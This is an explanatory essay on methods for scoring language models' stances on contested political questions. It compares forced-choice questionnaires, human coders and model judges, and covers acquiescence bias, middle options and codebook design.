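# Scoring a language model's stance on contested questions with human coders and model judges

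## What a stance score measures

A stance score records where a text stands on a contested question, meaning a question of value or policy on which informed people disagree and which has no agreed correct answer. Examples are whether the state may execute murderers, how high income tax should be and whether abortion should be legal. Researchers first scored people's writing, mostly speeches, forum debates and tweets. They now also score language models, the programs that chatbots such as ChatGPT use to write replies to a typed request (a prompt). Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) give a typical reason in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*: many voters use these systems for explanations and drafting before an election, and one-sided suggestions can shift users' views.

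Scoring starts from a proposition, a single sentence that a person can be for or against. Bruinsma and colleagues took 107 propositions from Swedish online voter guides, including one that Sweden should introduce a third legal gender. Stance is the position an answer expresses toward the proposition, meaning its direction (for or against) and its strength. Burnham (2023), in *Stance Detection*, defines it more briefly as how an individual would answer a proposition.

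The proposition has to be chosen before a text is labelled, because the label depends on it. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, discuss a tweet in which someone protests that the pregnant are more than walking incubators. The tweet is in favour if the target is the legalization of abortion, but against if the target is the pro-life movement.

### What stance is confused with

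Sentiment, the positive or negative emotion in a text, is a poor substitute for stance, though it long served as one. In Burnham's example, a writer who is excited to see Donald Trump out of the White House expresses positive sentiment but a negative stance toward Trump. Mohammad and colleagues had people label 4,163 tweets on five targets for stance and, separately, for sentiment. They then converted the human sentiment labels on the 1,249 tweets in their test set into stance labels, using for each target whichever rule worked better (positive means "for", or positive means "against"). The converted labels still averaged only 53.1 across the targets on the F-score, a measure of correct labelling on which 100 is perfect. On abortion they scored 41.3, compared with 40.3 for always guessing the most common label.

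Lean is an answer's position on a left–right scale. Daffara, Padó and Ceron (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Perspectives*, describe ideology as a stable system of ideas with no particular target, whereas a stance always has a target and can change from one target to the next. Bruinsma and colleagues point out that a model may look fairly neutral on an abstract left–right scale and still produce pro-environmental text on climate and tough-on-crime text on gangs. The field uses these terms loosely, however. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, use "stance" for a score from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right), which is a lean.

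Stance is separate from factual accuracy, even though arguments over contested questions are full of factual claims. Whether executions deter murder is an empirical question, but someone can report the deterrence research correctly and either support or oppose abolishing the death penalty. *Beyond Partisan Leaning* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) scored the two separately in a survey of 43 models. One axis measured partisan direction on topics such as abortion and immigration, and the other covered accuracy on misinformation and the models' concern about less polarized issues.

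Even-handedness, unlike stance, is a property of how a model treats paired requests. A tester asks for one essay in favour of abolition and one in favour of the death penalty, then compares how willingly and how well the model writes each. AI laboratories run such tests on their own models. In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) had OpenAI's GPT 5.4 mini write texts about climate change and scored them from −2 to +2, with urgent climate action at one end. Texts written for neutral requests averaged 0.06 points from the middle. When requests were phrased as if by supporters of urgent action, the texts averaged 1.98 points toward urgency, but when they were phrased as if by the opposite camp, the texts averaged 1.00 point toward that camp's view. A researcher who looked only at the neutral requests would find almost no stance and would miss that the model served the two camps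 unequally.

### Position, direction and strength

A stance score is a single value that represents whether an answer takes a position, which side it favors, and how strongly.

A text that reveals no position is easy to misread as neutral. Mohammad and colleagues gave their coders separate options for "neutral" and "no clue". Fewer than 1% of the tweets came out as neutral, so they merged the two options into "neither", which in their data nearly always meant that readers could not tell the stance. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel--Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) gives a similar warning, noting that a message of grief over civilian deaths could come from either side. Language models produce far more responses that deliberately take no position. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) coded 500 model responses by hand and found 93 neutral or ambivalent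 ones and 60 refusals. A single middle category is crude because, as Chalkidis notes, it combines answers that present both sides evenly, answers that decline to commit and answers that are truly ambivalent. Researchers need explicit rules for such cases, and the rules differ between studies.

The direction of a stance is easier to score than its strength. When Röttger and colleagues tested language models as coders, the best one almost never scored a "for" answer as "against" or the reverse. Most of its errors were about strength.

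Strength is a problem partly because the word can mean two things. A person who ticks "strongly agree" reports how convinced they are. Röttger and colleagues instead define strength by content. An answer is "only" for the proposition if it gives that side exclusively, and "mostly" for it if it also briefly mentions the other. A one-line reply that abolition is probably slightly better, with no counterargument, would therefore count as "only for" even though it expresses little conviction.

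### Three routes to a score

In a forced choice, the model being tested must pick from a list of options. Peng and colleagues asked the model whether it would favour using the US military to stop illegal border crossings, listed five options from "Strongly favor" to "Strongly oppose", and told it to answer with one of them. The option the model picks is the score, so no one has to interpret prose. The format comes from opinion surveys and lets researchers compare models with human respondents on the same items.

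Human coders score free-text answers, which the tested model writes in its own words. They follow a codebook, a set of written rules and examples that define each score. Two IssueBench researchers coded the 500 responses this way, and a third settled the 14 on which they disagreed. People can recognize qualifications and implied positions that a list of options leaves out, but reading is slow, and a study of this type may produce hundreds of thousands of answers.

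The remaining method is to give the codebook to a model judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) used three judges, which independently scored free-text answers of at most 50 words on a five-point scale, with the answering model's identity hidden. The final score was the median of their ratings, and human annotators checked a subset. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) uses both forced choice and a model judge. The tested model answers five multiple-choice prompts about each social media post and also writes open replies, which a separate judge sorts into the same stance categories.

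Studies score stance on several scales. The three-way scale (for, neither, against) is the oldest in common use. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) formally presents it as a function of a text or its author and a target fixed in advance. Five-point scales have a strong and a weak version of each side, and seven-point scales add one more grade per side. On a 0–10 scale, 5 is the midpoint. Wider ranges are used mostly for political lean. *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026) cites work by Le Mens and Gallego in which models placed sentences between 0 (extremely left-wing) and 100 (extremely right-wing).

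Stance scales are ordinal, which means their points are ordered but not necessarily evenly spaced. "Mostly for" lies between neutral and "only for", but the labels don't specify which it is closer to. Anyone who averages the scores assumes the steps are equal. On a scale from 1 ("only against") to 5 ("only for"), one "only for" answer and one neutral answer average 4, and so do two "mostly for" answers.

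Whether those two pairs match depends on the codebook. In Chalkidis's account, Röttger and colleagues used "mostly" for texts that favour one side "overwhelmingly (90%)", and Chalkidis lowered the figure to 75%. If a neutral text is evenly split, the shares for neutral, "mostly for" and "only for" are 50%, 90% and 100% under Röttger's rule and 50%, 75% and 100% under Chalkidis's. One neutral and one "only for" answer average 75% under both rules, while two "mostly for" answers average 90% under Röttger's and 75% under Chalkidis's. The steps between categories are therefore equal only under Chalkidis's thresholds, and only if strength means the share of a text that favours one side.

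Chalkidis reports average scores but lists the assumption that the steps between scale points are equal among the study's limitations. Chalkidis also warns that an average at the exact midpoint can come from uniformly balanced answers or from opposed answers that cancel out.

### One invented answer, scored three ways

The following answer is invented. The proposition is "The death penalty should be abolished."

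> There are serious arguments on both sides of this question. The evidence that executions deter murder is weak, and no court can undo a wrongful execution. On balance I lean towards abolition, though I accept that some victims' families may disagree.

In a forced-choice format, the model would instead pick from "strongly agree", "agree", "disagree" and "strongly disagree". If its choice matched the view above, it would pick "agree", and the score would not include its reasons or its concession. The choice might not match, because Röttger and colleagues cite evidence that models often express different stances in multiple-choice and open formats.

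A human coder with a five-point codebook would most likely record "mostly for". The opening sentence favours neither side. Of the four points that take a side, three support abolition (weak deterrence, irreversible error and the verdict itself) and one grants something to the opponents. This crude count gives 75%, just enough for "mostly for" under Chalkidis's rule. Under a literal 90% rule, the same answer is classed as neutral, although it plainly takes a side and fits the IssueBench description of a stance hedged by a small mention of the other side. The wording and the percentage in a single codebook can therefore lead a coder to different labels.

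A model judge given the 75% codebook should also return "mostly for" if it reads the answer as a person would. If it is told only to score the answer from 0 to 10, it might return 6, 7 or 8, with no rule for choosing among them. On a three-way scale, the score would be "for".

A left–right scale gives something else again. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, compute a lean from agreement with many statements. Two of the researchers first decided, for each statement, whether agreement is a left or a right position. For each side *d* they then take the share of answers that agree minus the share that disagree, and combine the two results:

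Bias(*d*) = P(agree, *d*) − P(disagree, *d*)

Lean = [Bias(right) − Bias(left)] / 2

The result runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Suppose the coders mark abolition as a left position. The invented answer then counts as one full agreement with a left statement, the same as an answer that calls every execution murder. If the model also rejected the reversed statement, that the state should keep the death penalty, Bias(left) would be 1 and Bias(right) would be −1, and those two answers alone would put the model at −1, the far left end. A judge using Fu and colleagues' scale from −10 to +10 could reasonably place the invented answer just left of zero. Where abolition has support across the spectrum, coders might assign it to neither side, and the answer would then have no measured lean even though its stance had not changed.

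### Reliability, validity and the correct reading

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent scorings of the same answers agree, and researchers express it with agreement coefficients. Validity is the degree to which a score reflects the stance the researcher set out to measure. High reliability does not guarantee validity. For example, three judges that scored every hedged answer as neutral would agree perfectly, but they would misscore any hedged answer that favors one side.

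A coder can misread a text's stance even when the underlying question has no correct answer, because the coder judges what the text expresses, not whether the state should execute people. Under Burnham's definition, a text expresses support for a position when an ordinary reader with the relevant context would infer that support. A coder who favours the death penalty and one who opposes it should therefore both record the invented answer as "for" abolition, and "against" would be an error whatever the coder's politics. The choice between "mostly for" and neutral is less clear, so the codebook needs a rule for it.

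A stance label depends heavily on how much context the coder has. Burnham compares two tweets that back the television network Univision, which had been in a dispute with Trump. Coders who apparently knew of the dispute labelled one tweet as against Trump, and coders who apparently did not know labelled the other neutral. In Burnham's own collection of tweets and congressional newsletters, human coders disagreed on 19.5% of the documents that mentioned Trump by name and on 34.0% of those that did not. For a model's answer, much of the missing context is in the prompt, so a coder can't assign a stance to "yes, on balance" without seeing the question.

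A stance score is meant to match what a human reader would infer, so a study needs human readings to show that its scores are valid. Chalkidis used three model judges from different countries, which agreed closely, but had no people label the stance of the responses. Chalkidis concedes that the judges' agreement does not show whether a human annotator would have given the same labels.

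## Making the model choose from fixed options

A forced-choice prompt has up to four parts: a question asking for the model's opinion, the proposition, a list of options and an instruction to pick one. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) used prompts such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition: The rich are too highly taxed", followed by four numbered options from "Strongly disagree" to "Strongly agree". In some tests, they also told the model to answer only with the label.

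A short program then reads the reply. Their program accepted a reply that named exactly one option, such as "3) Agree", and rejected one that began with "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Other researchers require a stricter format. *Whose Side Are You On?* required the model to return its choice in JSON, a machine-readable text format, with a brief justification.

Many studies take their propositions from the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions on subjects from the economy to religion and sex. Each proposition has four answer options, none of them neutral. The website converts a full set of answers into two coordinates, one running from left to right on economics and one from libertarian to authoritarian on social questions. Each answer is a stance, but the coordinates measure lean. The website keeps its weights secret, so *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026)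 reconstructed them by submitting answers and observing the scores. Going from one extreme option to the other on an average economic item moved the economic coordinate by 1.11 points, while the same change on an average social item moved the social coordinate by 0.47, less than half as much. Faulborn and colleagues add that there is little documentation of how the test was developed or tried out on people, and that one of its propositions is about astrology.

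Fixed options have the advantage of needing less computing, since the model writes only a few words. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had seven models answer all 62 propositions while playing each of 200,000 invented characters under three conditions, for about 260 million answers in total. *QSTN* (2025) compared eight ways of getting survey answers out of models and also found that restricting the answer took less computing than free text, though its task was to predict how people would answer, not to find the model's own stance.

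Anyone can run the same items again and count the answers the same way, but the model may not give the same answers. Researchers often limit this variation by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero. At default settings the answers can vary a good deal. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, put European survey questions to ten commercial models 20 times each. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer every time on 76.9% of the questions, and DeepSeek V4 on only 15.1%.

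### Does the chosen option match what the model would write?

Inferring a model's stance from the option it chooses assumes that the model would express the same position in its own words. People seldom ask a chatbot to choose from a numbered list of opinions, so if that assumption is wrong, the score describes behaviour that few users see.

Röttger and colleagues tested this in early 2024 on ten models from the Llama 2, Mistral 7B, Zephyr, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families, which newer models have since replaced. They first reviewed the 12 earlier papers they could find that gave the Political Compass Test to a language model. Ten of the 12 used prompts meant to force a choice, and one of these described forcing as a way to reveal the model's inherent biases. Only three checked robustness beyond repeating the same prompts.

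They then removed the forcing instruction but kept the options. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models gave no valid answers to the 62 propositions, and the fourth GPT model gave one. The most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, still gave no valid answer about a quarter of the time. In a hand-coded sample of these invalid answers, most argued both sides and outright refusals were rare. They object that if a model takes a side only when forced, that side is poor evidence about the model.

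The kind of pressure also mattered. The study tested four instructions of increasing force, the last of which warned that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. One Mistral model complied with all four every time, while the GPT-4 models gave almost no valid answers whatever the threat. The Llama 2 models followed plain instructions but stopped complying when the instructions included threats. The wording of the instruction therefore partly determines which models receive a score, yet many earlier papers did not publish their instructions.

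Only two models, one version each of Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, gave enough valid answers to be useful in the next test. The researchers wrote ten versions of the opening question with trivial differences, such as asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". Changing the wording switched Mistral between agreeing and disagreeing on 14 of the 62 propositions, and GPT-3.5 on 23. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when it asked for its "view". Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass under every wording, but each moved within it by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump as the test's website placed them in 2020.

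Finally, they removed the list of options and had the same two models write free text, again using ten versions of the prompt, which asked for formats such as a blog post, an opinion piece or a podcast contribution. GPT-4 labelled each text "agree", "disagree" or "neither". To check these labels, two authors labelled 200 of the texts by hand. They disagreed on five, giving a Fleiss' kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 93.1%, and a third author helped settle those. GPT-4 matched the hand labels on 99% of the Mistral texts and all of the GPT-3.5 texts.

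That accuracy is less impressive given that 158 of the 200 texts were plain disagreement, and a program that always returned "disagree" would have scored 79%. Only ten texts were "neither", so the check shows that GPT-4 could recognize a clearly stated side but gives little evidence of how well it handles hedged answers.

On 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model agreed under most of the multiple-choice prompts and disagreed under most of the free-text ones, and no proposition shifted the other way. Because these counts compare majorities over ten prompts, a single odd wording can't explain them. Free-text answers also contradicted each other across prompts, on 13 propositions for GPT-3.5 and ten for Mistral, slightly fewer than under multiple choice.

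The free-text prompts also told the model to take a "clear stance by either agreeing or disagreeing", so the experiment compares two formats that both force the model to take a side. It shows that listing the options changes the answer, but not what the models would have written if they hadn't been told to take a side. Judging by the unforced multiple-choice test, they often would not have taken one.

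The authors recommended tests that resemble actual use, a course that the lead author later followed in IssueBench, together with extensive checks on wording.

### Newer models

Much of this evidence comes from models that could barely follow the instruction, but newer models usually can. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) collected 12,250 questionnaire answers from seven models, including GPT-5, Grok and Claude, with three missing, all refusals by Claude. Compliance still varies with the model and the item. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) asked models which of two US policy proposals they would prefer the government to adopt. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always refused when its preferences between the two were close, and the study left it out of the results. Refusing the close pairs makes a model look more decided than it is,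 because its remaining answers cover only the pairs where it has a clear preference.

*Whose Side Are You On?* has the nearest equivalent to the free-text comparison on a newer model. Gemma-3-12B, a fairly small model from Google, reacted to 2,000 posts by politicians from ten countries, both by multiple choice and in free text. For 1,460 posts, at least four of its five multiple-choice answers agreed, so its forced-choice stance was fairly settled. That stance matched the stance of its written reply for 873 of those posts, or 59.8%.

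Because the options included "neutral" and "not sure", a mismatch could mean that the model took a side in one format and was neutral in the other, rather than reversing its stance. In a small human check, the study's model judge had labelled 31 of 35 replies correctly. Two annotators reviewed 30 mismatched cases, each with three answers, and found three wrong labels and 22 answers that expressed a stance weakly or with qualifications. Five answers were refusals, all in the multiple-choice format. Here the fixed options sometimes hid a stance that the model expressed elsewhere, whereas Röttger and colleagues worried that options could produce a stance that wasn't there.

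Models have also remained sensitive to wording. *Framing the Narrative* swapped politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", in otherwise identical questions. Across multiple-choice and free-text answers, the swap reversed the side taken in 16.9% of pairs for seven models with downloadable weights and in 4.2% for three closed commercial ones. These figures are not directly comparable with the 14 and 23 propositions of 2024, because swapping a loaded term changes a question's meaning somewhat, while replacing "opinion" with "view" leaves it almost unchanged. The gap between the two groups suggests that the problem is smaller in the strongest commercial systems.

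Bernardelle and colleagues tested reordering the options and rewording the prompt separately, on models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Reordering the options moved the average position of Llama 3.1 70B by 0.10 compass points on the economic axis and 0.05 on the social axis. Rewording the prompt moved it by 0.40 and 0.54. Larger models were generally less affected by reordering, but they were not consistently less affected by rewording.

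Changing the answer format can also change how models rank against each other. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which measured gender bias and not political stance, found that Mistral 7B was the most biased of three models when it chose from closed options and the least biased when it answered openly.

### Agreeing with a statement and with its opposite

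Answers in the 2024 experiment shifted only from agreement to disagreement, and a likely explanation is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Survey researchers have long known about this tendency in people, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate by Krosnick that puts the effect at around 10%. Acquiescence would explain the shift if it affected the two models when they chose from listed options but not when they wrote essays. A habit of arguing against statements in essays would produce the same pattern, and Röttger and colleagues noticed a general tendency toward disagreement in the free texts. Their data can't distinguish between the two explanations because they scored each proposition in one direction only.

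Hartmann and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on a negated version of the Political Compass Test, and it scored substantially more centrist than on the original. This suggests that the model was not answering from a settled position, which should have produced the same result on both versions.

The remedy is to ask each proposition together with its negation. Score both answers from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), and call the score on the proposition *a* and the score on the negation *b*. Suppose that each answer is the sum of a real stance *s*, which changes sign when the statement does, and a pull toward agreement *q*, which does not. Then *a* = *s* + *q* and *b* = −*s* + *q*, and solving for the two unknowns gives

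Stance: *s* = (*a* − *b*) / 2

Acquiescence: *q* = (*a* + *b*) / 2

| Score on "abolish the death penalty" | Score on "do not abolish the death penalty" | Stance | Acquiescence |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| +2 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who asked only the first question would record the model in the second row as supporting abolition. The second and fourth rows both have a stance of zero but differ in acquiescence, so both numbers are worth reporting. A negative *q* means the model tends to reject statements regardless of their content.

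The arithmetic can go wrong at the ends of the scale. A model with a real stance of +2 and a pull of +1 toward agreement would score +2 and −1, because the scale stops at +2, and the formulas would return a stance of 1.5 and an acquiescence of 0.5. The second statement also has to be a true negation of the first. Faulborn and colleagues had GPT-4 write political opposites, and for a statement in favour of a strong leader who does not have to bother with parliament, it produced one calling a democratic leader who works with parliament "crucial". Someone could consistently reject both. Tag questions are worse. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* criticizes an earlier test for adding "don't you agree" to its items, because "yes" is an ambiguous reply to such a question.

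Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, applied the remedy to disputes between the United States and China. One item stated that a formal US commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability in the Taiwan Strait than to undermine it, and its partner swapped "preserve" and "undermine". They gave seven such pairs to 11 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each model answered every statement 64 times in English and 64 times in Mandarin, for a total of 19,712 answers. A program could score 92% of these directly, and a model judge scored nearly all the rest. They flipped signs where needed so that every item's scale ran from −2 (pro-China) to +2 (pro-US), then averaged the two versions.

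Mistral Small agreed more than any other model, with a raw agreement of +1.22, yet its stance after averaging was +0.045, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Asking each question in only one direction would have made it appear to hold strong opinions, whose direction depended on the researcher's phrasing. Qwen3.6 Plus also often failed to reverse its answer when the statement was reversed, but its stance was still −0.73. On questions of scientific consensus, such as whether human activity is the main driver of recent warming, some models reached +2 with no acquiescence, as they should if the method works.

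The paper's own measure of acquiescence, swing, is harder to interpret. Mistral and Qwen have the same swing, 0.22, which the authors present as proof that two equally agreeable models can differ in stance. But a swing of 0.22 seems inconsistent with a raw agreement of +1.22. This is probably because they compute swing after flipping the signs, so agreement on an item where "agree" is pro-China cancels agreement on one where it is pro-US. Raw agreement is closer to the *q* above. This objection doesn't affect Mistral's near-zero stance, but it may undermine the claim that the two models are equally acquiescent.

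Guey and colleagues acknowledge that the pair of questions can't distinguish a conviction from a tendency to agree only with certain content, such as anything that sounds conciliatory. The design also doesn't show what the model would write in an ordinary conversation.

Acquiescence can also look like a shift toward whichever side's premise a statement contains. In one part of *Framing the Narrative*, models rated statements with a built-in premise from either side of an issue, and the researchers reversed the scores for one side before comparing them. A model that agrees with both statements then appears to shift by *a* − (−*b*) in the notation above, which is twice the acquiescence. The researchers acknowledge that part of the effect may be endorsement of the premise, and they found a particularly strong premise effect in free text, where there was no list of options to agree with.

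### Whether to offer a middle option

The Political Compass Test makes every respondent take a side. Survey research on people gives reasons for caution about adding a "neutral" option. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, cite Nowlis and colleagues (2002) to support the view that a middle category adds ambiguity more than it measures neutrality. A person who chooses it may be torn between two strong considerations, may not care, or may prefer not to say. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a middle option cannot replace an explicit option to decline.

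The same ambiguity affects models, and training seems to have made it more important. *Whose Side Are You On?* compared three models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The share of neutral choices rose from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen. Many of the inconsistencies between answers to the paper's five prompts were shifts between a side and the middle. For the tuned Gemma model, agreement across prompts was 49.5% with all options counted and 68.2% without the "neutral" and "not sure" answers.

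A middle option makes scores less stable, but that is a weak reason to leave it out. A model that wavers between "agree" and "neutral" has a mild or conditional stance, and removing the middle option turns this into a steady "agree" that overstates it. Leaving it out doesn't reliably prevent neutral answers either. Guey and colleagues offered four options and no midpoint, yet ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite stayed neutral or refused on 57.7% of its items, and the researchers had to enter those answers as zeros.

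On this evidence, the better design offers "neutral" and "prefer not to answer" as separate options and reports how often the model chooses each. This design is not well tested. Wachter and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had studied how an option to decline would change a model's forced answers. They collected free text instead and put refusals in a separate category.

### The case for keeping fixed options

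Bernardelle and colleagues defend fixed options but accept that they miss much of what an open answer contains, and they limit their claims to positions on the Political Compass Test. They argue that free text would be "computationally impractical" with hundreds of millions of answers to collect. They are also interested in differences between conditions, such as how far a model's position moves when it plays one character instead of another. A distortion that affects every condition equally cancels out in such comparisons, so fixed options may be better for measuring these differences than for establishing where a model stands.

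They also argue that different questionnaires give results that lean in the same direction. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) supports this with a wider range of methods. Rozado gave four political questionnaires to 20 chat models and also analysed their free text for vocabulary, policy recommendations and tone toward politicians. All four methods placed the chat models, on average, on the same side of the centre. For raw models without assistant training, the questionnaires gave results near the middle, while the text methods placed them slightly to one side. Rozado added the text methods because he accepts that forced choice has limited validity outside the test.

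The text-based results count for more here than the agreement among the three questionnaires, because a model's tendency to agree with whatever statement it is given (acquiescence) can skew all three in the same way. The questionnaires also match only loosely. Faulborn and colleagues ranked 11 models by political lean, once using the Political Compass Test and once using items from the World Values Survey, an established academic survey. The rank correlations (Kendall's tau, where 1 is an identical order) were 0.71 for economic issues and 0.6 for cultural issues, and the Political Compass Test exaggerated the lean of GPT-3.5.

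A model's overall direction can also stay the same across wordings when its answers to single questions are unreliable. In the 2024 experiment, both models stayed in one quarter of the compass under all ten wordings, but their answers reversed on 14 and 23 propositions. Averaging over 62 items hides reversals that partly cancel. The stable average is somewhat reassuring for a researcher who wants to measure a model's general lean, but it doesn't help one who wants to measure its stance on the death penalty and has only one item or a handful to use.

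Wightman and colleagues put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The prompt asked for a whole number on the survey's scale, but no format was enforced, so the models could add words or decline. The researchers then mapped the replies to the survey's options. Many replies were just a number. For the others, the researchers wrote extraction rules, which were 97.6% accurate on 127 such replies that they checked by hand.

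Most of those 127 replies were refusals or invalid answers, so the figure mainly shows that the rules can recognize a non-answer and is weak evidence that they can find a position in prose. The models were also free to decline, and refusal rates ranged from 0.8% for one Mistral model to 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. To compare all ten models, the researchers dropped eight questions that at least one model never answered. Most of the eight were about controversial topics or particular institutions, so the comparison lost some of the questions on which a stance score would have been most informative.

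## Human coders reading free-text answers

When a model answers in its own words, a coder has to decide how much a concession or a hedge should affect the stance score. Political scientists have made the same kind of judgment about party manifestos for decades, and their procedure works for model answers with a few changes.

### From codebook to frozen labels

Before coding starts, the codebook has to define what receives a score. The coding manual by Dolezal, Ennser-Jedenastik and colleagues, in *Analyzing Manifestos in their Electoral Context*, opens with a procedure for dividing Austrian manifestos into units, followed by some 18 pages of issue categories. With language models, the unit is usually the whole answer. This is simpler, but coders then need a rule for an answer that argues one side for three paragraphs and ends by endorsing neither side.

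The codebook also states the proposition, and its examples should include borderline cases. It should separate the reasons a text can fall in the middle. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (Banik, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) does this in its labels for news headlines and Facebook posts about the Israel–Palestine conflict, although it codes bias, which is not quite stance. "Unbiased" means that a text represents all sides fairly, "unclear" means that it gives too little context to tell, and "biased against both" means that it portrays both sides negatively.

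Implied stance needs the most careful rules, because a text can leave little doubt about its position without ever stating it. The guidelines for the stance task at SemEval-2016, a contest in which research teams test language software on shared data, deal with this directly. Mohammad and colleagues wrote them for the tweets described earlier. Their readers did not have to find a statement of support. They had to say whether they could infer support from the tweet, and the guidelines listed five grounds for answering yes:

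- The tweet explicitly supports the target.
- It supports a person or thing aligned with the target.
- It opposes a person or thing other than the target, and support for the target follows from that.
- It takes no side on anything but contains information that reveals the writer's support.
- It reveals nothing about the writer's own view but echoes someone else's support, for instance in a quotation or a retweet.

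A matching list covered opposition. Under these rules, an answer that only describes five wrongful executions and never mentions abolishing the death penalty counts as "for" abolition on the fourth ground.

The fifth ground works for tweets but badly for language models. Someone who retweets a bishop's condemnation of executions probably agrees with the bishop. A model that reports the same condemnation may be listing arguments from both sides or answering a user who asked what the churches think. A codebook for model answers should therefore tell coders to ignore reported views unless the answer endorses them or reports only one side without having been asked to.

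Coders then practise on examples. Mohammad and colleagues, who used paid online workers, mixed in tweets that they had already labelled themselves and excluded workers who got too many of these wrong. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) give candidates for their expert panels both pre-scored and deliberately ambiguous cases, and assess how thorough the candidates' reasoning is rather than whether their answers match the researchers' own. Screening by correct answers selects people who already interpret texts as the researchers do, which raises agreement without showing that the researchers' interpretation is right. Screening by reasoning avoids that problem but depends on the judgment of whoever does the screening.

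Before coding starts, the researchers remove the name of the model that wrote each answer and shuffle the answers, so that coders do not read 50 answers in a row from the same model. They should also delete phrases in which the model identifies itself or its maker. They keep the user's request, which coders need as context.

At least two people then code each answer without seeing each other's codes, but they can easily influence each other if they discuss cases. Banik and colleagues had three researchers label posts separately but also meet weekly to settle ambiguous cases. Their agreement of 0.65 to 0.68 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, may therefore partly reflect habits the three developed together. Three newcomers with only the written guidelines might agree less. It is better to measure agreement on a batch of answers that the coders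 have not discussed.

Coders settle disagreements through discussion, a vote or a third person's decision, a step called adjudication. If the same kind of disagreement recurs, the codebook is probably at fault, and the researchers have to revise it and recode the affected answers.

Goldfarb and colleagues then fix their standards and the expert labels before they adjust a model judge to match them, and after that only the judge may change. Without this rule, researchers will be tempted to recheck human labels that differ from the judge's, and they are much less likely to recheck those that match. Agreement would rise even if the judge had not improved.

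Few projects can afford to do all this on a large scale. *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts Through Natural Language Understanding* (Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues, 2025) describes two long-running projects that code political documents, the Manifesto Project and the Comparative Policy Agendas Project. These employed hundreds of trained annotators over decades and spent millions of dollars, and the Manifesto Project alone covers more than three million sentences. Benoit and colleagues point out that nobody knows how reproducible the results are, because repeating the work would cost too much. They propose language models as the cheaper alternative, so they have an interest in the comparison, but their point is a fair warning that a large hand-coded dataset is not automatically reliable.

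### What coders expect a text to say

Hiding the model's name matters because coders use what they know about an author. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, tested this with ten coders and 200 statements about immigration from Austrian manifestos. They removed all party names and randomly attributed each statement to one of four parties or to none. One coder could therefore see "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" attributed to the Greens, while another saw it attributed to the radical-right Freedom Party. The coders marked each statement as positive toward immigration, negative, or neutral or unclear.

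Labels from the two outer parties changed the codes. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024), which later repeated the experiment on language models, reprints the human results as coefficients from an ordered logistic regression. The Green label's coefficient was 1.18, which roughly tripled the odds of a more favourable code compared with no label. The Freedom Party label's was −0.92, which cut those odds to about 40% of their no-label level. (The abstract of the original article reverses the direction of the Freedom Party effect.) The coefficients for the Social Democrats (0.00) and the centre-right People's Party (−0.09) were not distinguishable from zero.

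The Green label raised the probability of a positive code by 22 percentage points, and 19 of those points came from the neutral category. The label therefore mostly changed the coding of statements that coders would otherwise have called neutral, and did little to turn negative codes into positive ones. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer likewise conclude that coders rely on party labels when a statement is ambiguous. Hedged and balanced answers from a language model are ambiguous in the same way, so knowing the model's name would probably bias coders most on those answers.

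It was reasonable for the coders to take the party into account if the aim was to find out where it stands, since "modern and objective" may well mean something different from Austria's Freedom Party than from the Greens. That defence fails if the aim is to find out what the text expresses. It fails completely in a comparison of models, because a coder who expects Grok to sound conservative would put the expected result into the data.

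The experiment is small, however. The standard errors on the two centrist labels were 0.21, so the data are compatible with either label raising or lowering the odds by about a third or more, and "no effect of centrist parties" is too strong a conclusion. The experiment also covers only one country and one issue, and it used party names, so it doesn't measure how much a model's name would sway a coder.

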